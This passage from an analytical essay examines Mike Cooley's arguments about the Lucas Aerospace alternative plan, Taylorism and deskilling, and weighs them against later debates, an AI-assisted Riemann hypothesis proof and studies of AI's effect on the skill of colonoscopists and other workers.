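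The hobcart was a simple vehicle for children with spina bifida, a condition of the spine that can leave them unable to walk. Its designer, Mike Parry Evans, normally worked on complex systems. He took a clay mould of a child's back to get the shape right, and told Cooley that the child's pleasure in the cart meant more to him than the abstract problems of military work. Lucas refused to make it, saying it did not fit its product range. Young offenders in a Borstal, a youth prison, made about 500 instead. That is good evidence that people wanted the cart and that it was easy to make, but such a simple product would not have kept many aerospace engineers in work.

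The heat pump had better commercial prospects. A heat pump works like a refrigerator in reverse, drawing heat from outside a house and releasing it indoors. Most run on electricity, and power stations waste much of the energy in their fuel as heat. The Lucas design had its own gas engine, whose waste heat could also warm the house. Cooley claimed it gave 2.8 times as much useful heat as burning the gas directly, and about twice as much as an electric heat pump, but he did not say under what conditions.

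Cooley told the audience that Lucas had refused to produce the heat pump on the grounds that it would be unprofitable, even though a secret company report put the European market at about £1 billion by 1986. A large market would have attracted competitors too, so the report does not prove that Lucas would have made money. Cooley left out that the company had worked on the idea. Elliott reports that managers at Burnley, the largest site, agreed to a development programme in September 1976 and then to two prototypes, which were tested in council houses in Milton Keynes.

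### Why Lucas refused

Lucas management never saw the whole plan. The stewards estimated that about half the products would be profitable, and feared that the company would take those and drop the rest. According to Elliott, they therefore gave management only an outline that concentrated on twelve products, chosen partly because making them would require several sites to work together. This was sensible bargaining, but it meant that management could not have properly judged the other 138.

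The company replied in April 1976 that it would concentrate on aerospace and defence, where it had the experience to work efficiently and profitably. It rejected the idea that its existing products were not socially useful, arguing that people need civil aircraft for business and pleasure and the country needs military aircraft for defence. Management also said that the recent defence cuts had hardly affected the firm, according to *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017), a history based on government and union archives. McLoughlin finds some support for this in the government's plan to cut aerospace employment by only about 4% over five years.

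Cooley thought the real reason was power. If Lucas made the heat pump, he said, it would be admitting that workers could decide what to produce and in whose interest. The company's behaviour partly supports this. It refused to recognise the combine and offered to discuss products only site by site, through the official unions. *The Engineer*, a fairly conservative magazine, complained that Lucas had "scuttled potentially profitable ideas". But the Burnley managers agreed to develop heat pumps, which suggests that the company objected less to new products than to negotiating about them with the combine.

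Union officials, as well as employers, wanted to keep the combine out. McLoughlin shows that Labour ministers repeatedly sent the stewards back to the official unions. The umbrella body for those unions, the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, then declined to recognise them because its constitution did not provide for combine committees. The Trades Union Congress encouraged the stewards at first, but withdrew when a member union complained. Employers' desire for control is therefore only part of the explanation, because these union officials were protecting their own right to negotiate.

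There were also economic objections. In a May 1977 paper, the industry minister Les Huckfield argued that a large move from military to civil work would take about five years, that firms would have to win new markets, and that the new jobs must not take work from people already supplying those markets. Cooley argued that unemployment was expensive too. He reckoned that an unemployed worker with a family cost the state about 60% of the average industrial wage in benefits and another 40% in lost revenue, so the government could pay the whole wage without being worse off.

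The calculation holds only for people who would otherwise have stayed unemployed, and it leaves out the cost of materials and machinery. It also leaves Huckfield's last point unresolved, because subsidising heat pumps could put someone at another heating firm out of work.

After the refusal, the government, the company and the unions agreed in February 1979 to examine alternative products that might save jobs (Hansard, 1980). Labour lost office three months later.

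### Cooley's dismissal

Cooley lost his job soon afterwards, in 1980, though some accounts give the year as 1981 and say only that Lucas "effectively" dismissed him. The company complained about how he spent his time, while his supporters believed it was punishing him for the plan. The two explanations overlap because he spent much of that time on a committee that the company refused to recognise, though the stewards regarded its work as union business.

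MPs said that other people connected with the campaign had also been dismissed or faced dismissal. Hansard (1980) records that on 24 April the Labour MP Michael Meacher asked the government to withdraw a loan to Lucas over the "summary sacking" of a union committee coordinator, whom he did not name. Four days later another MP, Frank Allaun, said that Ernie Scarbrow, a leader of the combine, faced dismissal for being too active in carrying out the 1979 agreement. Huckfield, now in opposition, spoke up for Scarbrow, though as a minister he had turned down the combine's requests for help. The Conservative minister did not accept Allaun's account and said the matter was for the company and the unions. These allegations come from politicians who sided with the stewards, but they make it less likely that Cooley was dismissed simply for his timekeeping.

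Cooley may also have had less protection than most union leaders. According to an obituary by the socialist group rs21, his belief in union democracy and willingness to work with other revolutionary groups put him at odds with the Communist Party, which wanted control of his union.

### Did Taylorism destroy their confidence?

Hill objects that Cooley's own story partly contradicts his claim that Taylorism would stifle workers' self-confidence and range of skills, since the Lucas workers showed both.

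One reply is that Taylorism had not gone very far at Lucas. Elliott describes a firm that made small batches of precision equipment and employed 2,000 skilled engineers, designers, draughtsmen and technicians. If these workers had kept their confidence because they had kept their skills, the plan would support Cooley's theory. One test would be whether workers in the most routine jobs contributed fewer ideas.

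But Cooley ruled out this defence. In the 1981 speech, he said that technical skill "really had nothing to do with what happened" and that some of the most exciting developments were among unskilled and deskilled people. If he was right, routine work had not destroyed their confidence, and Hill's objection stands. However, Cooley gave no examples of these developments, and the one inventor he named was Parry Evans, whom he called one of the world's leading systems designers. All of this would fit a weaker version of Cooley's claim, that routine work gives people little chance to develop their abilities but a campaign or a good questionnaire can still bring them out.

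### A plan mostly left on paper

Since Lucas never carried out most of the plan, nobody knows whether it would have saved jobs. The nearest thing to a test came in 1975 at Hemel Hempstead, where the company wanted to stop making ball screws for industrial machinery, which would have eliminated 480 jobs. Elliott says that the stewards wrote a forty-page study showing that the market was growing. They also banned overtime and threatened to occupy the plant, and management reversed its decision. The stewards evidently understood the business well, but ball screws were an existing product with customers waiting, and the stewards had used industrial pressure as well as argument.

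The same problem makes it hard to judge Elliott's claim that the campaign was succeeding in 1977. Lucas had announced about 1,100 redundancies that February, and none had taken place by November. The plan may have helped by attracting publicity and giving the workers something to demand. But the workers had also banned overtime, refused to move some parts and threatened to strike, and these actions might have been enough without the plan.

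The economist Grahame Thompson, whose 1983 review McLoughlin quotes, argued that products could be technically sound and useful without being financially viable. He thought the stewards should have concentrated on a few products they could sell. He also questioned their view of what was useful, since many people would consider defending the country useful. The stewards had partly conceded this point. They had consulted community groups and trades councils, but Elliott says they knew that one group of workers could not produce a representative assessment of what society needed.

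Lucas was also an unusually favourable place to try such a plan. Rai (2016), in *The Lucas Aerospace Plan*, points out that its skilled workforce and short production runs made it adaptable, and that half its income came from military work, almost all for the British government. Ministers therefore had more influence over the company than over most private firms. Their failure to use it suggests that similar plans elsewhere would have struggled to get started, but it is not evidence that the products would have failed.

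Even less is known about the proposed teams of shop-floor and technical staff, because Lucas never set them up to make the new products. Of the three products, only the hobcart went beyond prototypes, and young prisoners at a Borstal made it. Cooley said social workers there had noticed an "extraordinary humanising effect" on the prisoners.

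## How reviewers, researchers and later events have judged the book

One early review came from the Socialist Party of Great Britain, a small Marxist party. B. K. McNeeney, in *Book Review*, called the book "tantalizing, awkward but informative" and complained that Cooley never says whether or how a socialist society could use the new technology.

McNeeney gave the example of a computer-controlled factory that designs a component at the limit of what its program can handle. A craftsman can only say that the component seems wrong, while the programmer can produce any amount of technical argument that it will work. The component may run for years before it fails and the craftsman turns out to be right. A socialist society could put disputes about design to a vote, but McNeeney asked whether the two sides would be evenly matched. McNeeney thought this question was the core of the book and that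 Cooley had not answered it.

The criticism is fair, and Cooley's own account of tacit knowledge makes it harder to answer. If skilled workers cannot put everything they know into words, they will be at a disadvantage in any meeting, even a democratic one. The Lucas stewards partly avoided this problem by letting people answer their questionnaire with a model. McNeeney similarly advised trying the technology and abandoning it if it does not work. That advice suits a child's cart, which anyone can watch in use, but not a component that takes years to fail.

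### Lenin and the Taylor system

McNeeney was much harsher about Cooley's account of Russia. Cooley had described the Russian revolution as a socialist transformation that went wrong because Lenin introduced Taylor's methods, and McNeeney called this a howler. The Socialist Party of Great Britain held that Russia had never become socialist, so Taylorism could not have undone socialism there. If the party was right, Cooley can't use Russia as an example of what Taylorism does to socialism, but his argument doesn't depend on that example because he expected Taylorism to do harm under any owner.

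Lenin was calling in 1918 for the measures that McNeeney dates to after 1920. In "The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government", he described the Taylor system as combining "refined brutality" with great scientific achievements in the analysis of work, and wanted Russia to adopt the science. He also wanted to try piece-work and defended giving individual railway managers unlimited powers.

Scholars disagree about how far Lenin meant to go in adopting Taylorism. Scoville (2001), in *The taylorization of Vladimir Ilich Lenin*, argues that Lenin was scornful of Taylorism in 1913 but by 1918 thought socialism impossible without it. Devinatz (2003), in *Lenin as Scientific Manager Under Monopoly Capitalism, State Capitalism, and Socialism*, replies that the change was more gradual. In 1914 Lenin had written that workers' committees would one day organise labour rationally and cut working hours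 by three-quarters. Devinatz also argues that Lenin regarded Taylorism as a temporary measure. Lenin told workers in 1918 that it was "a step back", and he never specifically discussed using it under socialism. Hill defends Lenin on the grounds that economic crisis and the threat of foreign intervention left the government few options.

Others had taken Cooley's side of the dispute long before he wrote his book. Devinatz quotes the Left Communists, Lenin's opponents within his own party, who warned that the new labour discipline would "diminish the class initiative, activity and organisation of the proletariat". This is very close to Cooley's objection that people who follow instructions all day do not learn to run a society. Calling the measure temporary does not answer the objection, because the transition to socialism was when Russian workers most needed to learn. But showing that Taylorism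 held them back would require separating its effects from those of civil war and economic collapse.

### Braverman and his critics

Cooley's argument about capitalist workplaces is part of a larger dispute that the American writer Harry Braverman began in 1974 with *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. Braverman argued that employers use scientific management to take skill and autonomy away from workers. Cooper and Taylor (2000) list the main objections to his argument in *From Taylorism to Ms Taylor*. Some critics said that he ignored workers' resistance, and others said that he ignored their consent.

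Friedman's objection is the most damaging to Cooley. In 1977 Friedman pointed out that managers can also control workers through "responsible autonomy", which means giving them discretion and relying on them to use it in the firm's interest. An employer who needs adaptable people may get more out of them this way than with detailed instructions. Lucas may well have been such an employer. If managers have several ways of keeping control, Cooley's "relentless drive to control" does not explain why they would choose the one that removes skill.

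New technology can also create skilled work. In *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici describe a paper mill that Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where automation let production workers control more of the process and they took over some of their managers' functions. In a 1984 review, Attewell and Rule reported both deskilling and upgrading, and found it difficult to say which was more common. How a firm uses its computers seems to matter. Holm and Lorenz (2022) found that workers had less autonomy and less control over their pace where firms used computers to give them orders. The effect was strongest in medium-skilled jobs.

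Peter Armstrong made the best reply to these objections in 1988, arguing that Braverman had never claimed that every new machine deskills its user. He read deskilling as a tendency of the whole economy, which local conditions can interrupt or reverse for a time, so one paper mill does not refute it. Cooper and Taylor agree, and add that the tendency should be visible over decades. They looked for it among accounting clerks, tracing the job's history from the mid-nineteenth century and analysing more than 1,000 advertisements in the Glasgow *Herald* from 1974 to 1996. They concluded that most of the work had been deskilled on Frederick Taylor's principles, and that the extra pay bookkeepers once earned for their skill had almost disappeared.

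This is better evidence of a long-term trend than anything Cooley offered, though it covers only one group of occupations, and advertisements record what employers ask for rather than what the job needs. Armstrong's defence is also hard to test, because a tendency that allows for local exceptions is compatible with almost any single case. Cooley made predictions about particular offices, including the fourteen that Trushell tested in Scotland, and a trend over decades does not make the failed predictions correct.

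### A journal and a reissue

The book influenced researchers most clearly through the journal *AI & Society*. Karamjit Gill, the journal's editor, came across the book in 1981 at a summer school at the University of Sussex. By Gill's account, he worked with Cooley at the Greater London Enterprise Board in 1985–86. Cooley introduced him to Rosenbrock and other European researchers and sponsored a research visit to the United States, where the idea for a journal took shape. Gill wanted to call it *Knowledge and Society*, but Springer, the publisher, proposed the present title and accepted Cooley's subtitle, which described it as a journal of "human-centred systems". Many of the people Gill had met through Cooley joined its boards.

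Gill writes that the book is still central to the journal's development. But he was paying tribute to a colleague, and most of what he describes is help that Cooley gave in person. He says the journal's focus was human-centred systems for its first decade, then machine intelligence, and later knowledge, culture and communication.

Cooley was an early user of the idea of human-centred systems and did a good deal to spread it. His 1980 article on Taylorism discusses such systems, and Gill's tribute describes a human-centred tradition that Cooley and a number of other thinkers were already developing in the 1970s. Admirers sometimes credit the book with coining the phrase "human-centred systems", but Gill does not, and Cooley's early use of the idea does not make the book the origin of the phrase.

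When Spokesman reissued the book, left-wing reviewers were at least as interested in the Lucas Plan as in computers. Britain was debating whether to renew Trident, its nuclear-armed submarines, and the unions Unite and GMB supported renewal to protect jobs. A GMB official dismissed promises of other work as "Alice in Wonderland politics". Hill recommended the book as an answer to this. In a *Morning Star* review, *How technology can make us masters of our own destiny*, Green also connected the plan with Trident and called Cooley "ahead of his time".

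However, the unions were worried about jobs, and the plan could not reassure them because Lucas never carried out most of it. Hill wondered whether anyone had diverted technology from its "linear drive" since 1980, but did not try to answer.

### Can a machine be creative?

Cooley's statement that machines are "totally non-creative" was easier to defend in 1987 than it is now. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several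 independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Cooley's premise is now false, though it could be defended in two ways. One is to say that Alpöge supplied the creative part. Alpöge did guide the approach, but also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The other is to say that Claude only recombined existing mathematics. But mathematicians had been trying to do the same for more than 160 years, and if one of them had succeeded alone, nobody would have hesitated to call the work creative.

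This weakens Cooley's practical reason for human-centred systems. He thought people should stay in charge of design partly because they have imagination and machines do not, and Rosenbrock's software depended on a similar division of abilities. Anyone who uses that reason now has to show that, for the task in question, the person still contributes something the machine cannot. Cooley also thought that a job that requires no imagination is a bad job for a human being, however good the product, and that reason is unaffected.

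Mathematics is also a special case because a computer can verify that a proof is correct without relying on anyone's opinion, whereas no such check can show whether a hospital department suits the people who work there. The nurses who objected to the Harness preparation room knew how their hospitals ran, and the designers had not allowed for this. A machine that produced better designs would still need such information from somebody, so its creativity does not settle who should judge the result.

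### Does relying on a machine erode skill?

Cooley's claim about the loss of skill is easier to test, and some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors performed without AI help after four Polish clinics introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

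From then on, the clinics switched the software on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

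The study was observational, so something else could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The doctors may also have been more hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking. They also point out that the biggest falls were at the two clinics with the highest starting rates, and that those rates might have come down anyway if they had been high partly by chance.

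The examinations with the software switched on raise another doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% when working without it a few months earlier. The gap is small enough to be chance. But randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so if the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, the assisted rate should have been above the old one. A change in the patients or in the pace of work would have lowered both rates, as would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

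Even if the software was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the software. If so, this was a bad habit that they might drop quickly, whereas the architects in Cooley's story struggled to return to ordinary design. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this Polish study.

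A Norwegian trial suggests that any such effect may be temporary. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The measure this time was the proportion of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

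| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well once the software was removed as they had before using it. They seem to have neither learned from the software nor lost skill by using it.

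The trial could have missed a modest loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group had by then been in the study for about two years on average, so ordinary practice may have offset some decline. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the software and may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish results to timing, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline and the doctors who were already good at it improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result "a reassuring signal". However, three years of practice could have hidden a loss there too.

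All these doctors still carried out the whole examination themselves. Skill is probably at greater risk when a machine takes over a task completely. Crowston and Bolici describe a company that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied in 2023. It relied on a highly automated accounting package, and when it switched to a less automated one, its accountants could no longer carry out one of their own processes. This is only one company, but its experience is much closer to what Cooley feared than that of the clinics.

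A job can also come to require less skill without its workers losing any. In a 2022 experiment by Campero and colleagues, 50 non-programmers used an early language model to build a web page, and 95% of them finished in about the same time as professionals using the same model. The programmers still had their knowledge, but an employer no longer needed it for this task and could pay less to have the work done.

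Machines do sometimes take over the dull part of a job. Jia and colleagues (2024) studied 40 agents selling credit cards by telephone, half of whom used an AI system that made the first call and passed on the customers who seemed interested. The agents with the system sold more, and the best of them were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the weakest, because the work left to them was the part that took skill. CAD's defenders had promised designers the same division of work. The firm could divide sales work this way because finding out whether a customer is interested comes before persuading them to buy. Cooley objected that design cannot be divided like this, and the sales study is not evidence against his view.

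People who are still learning may have the most to lose. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, warns that AI makes senior engineers faster but can deprive junior ones of the work with experts that they would have learned from. Beane wants organisations to design AI around developing skill from the start. There is some evidence that they can. Crowston and Bolici report that Arnold and colleagues (2023) designed a system whose interface showed how experts organise their knowledge and explained its advice, and that novices who used it became more skilled.
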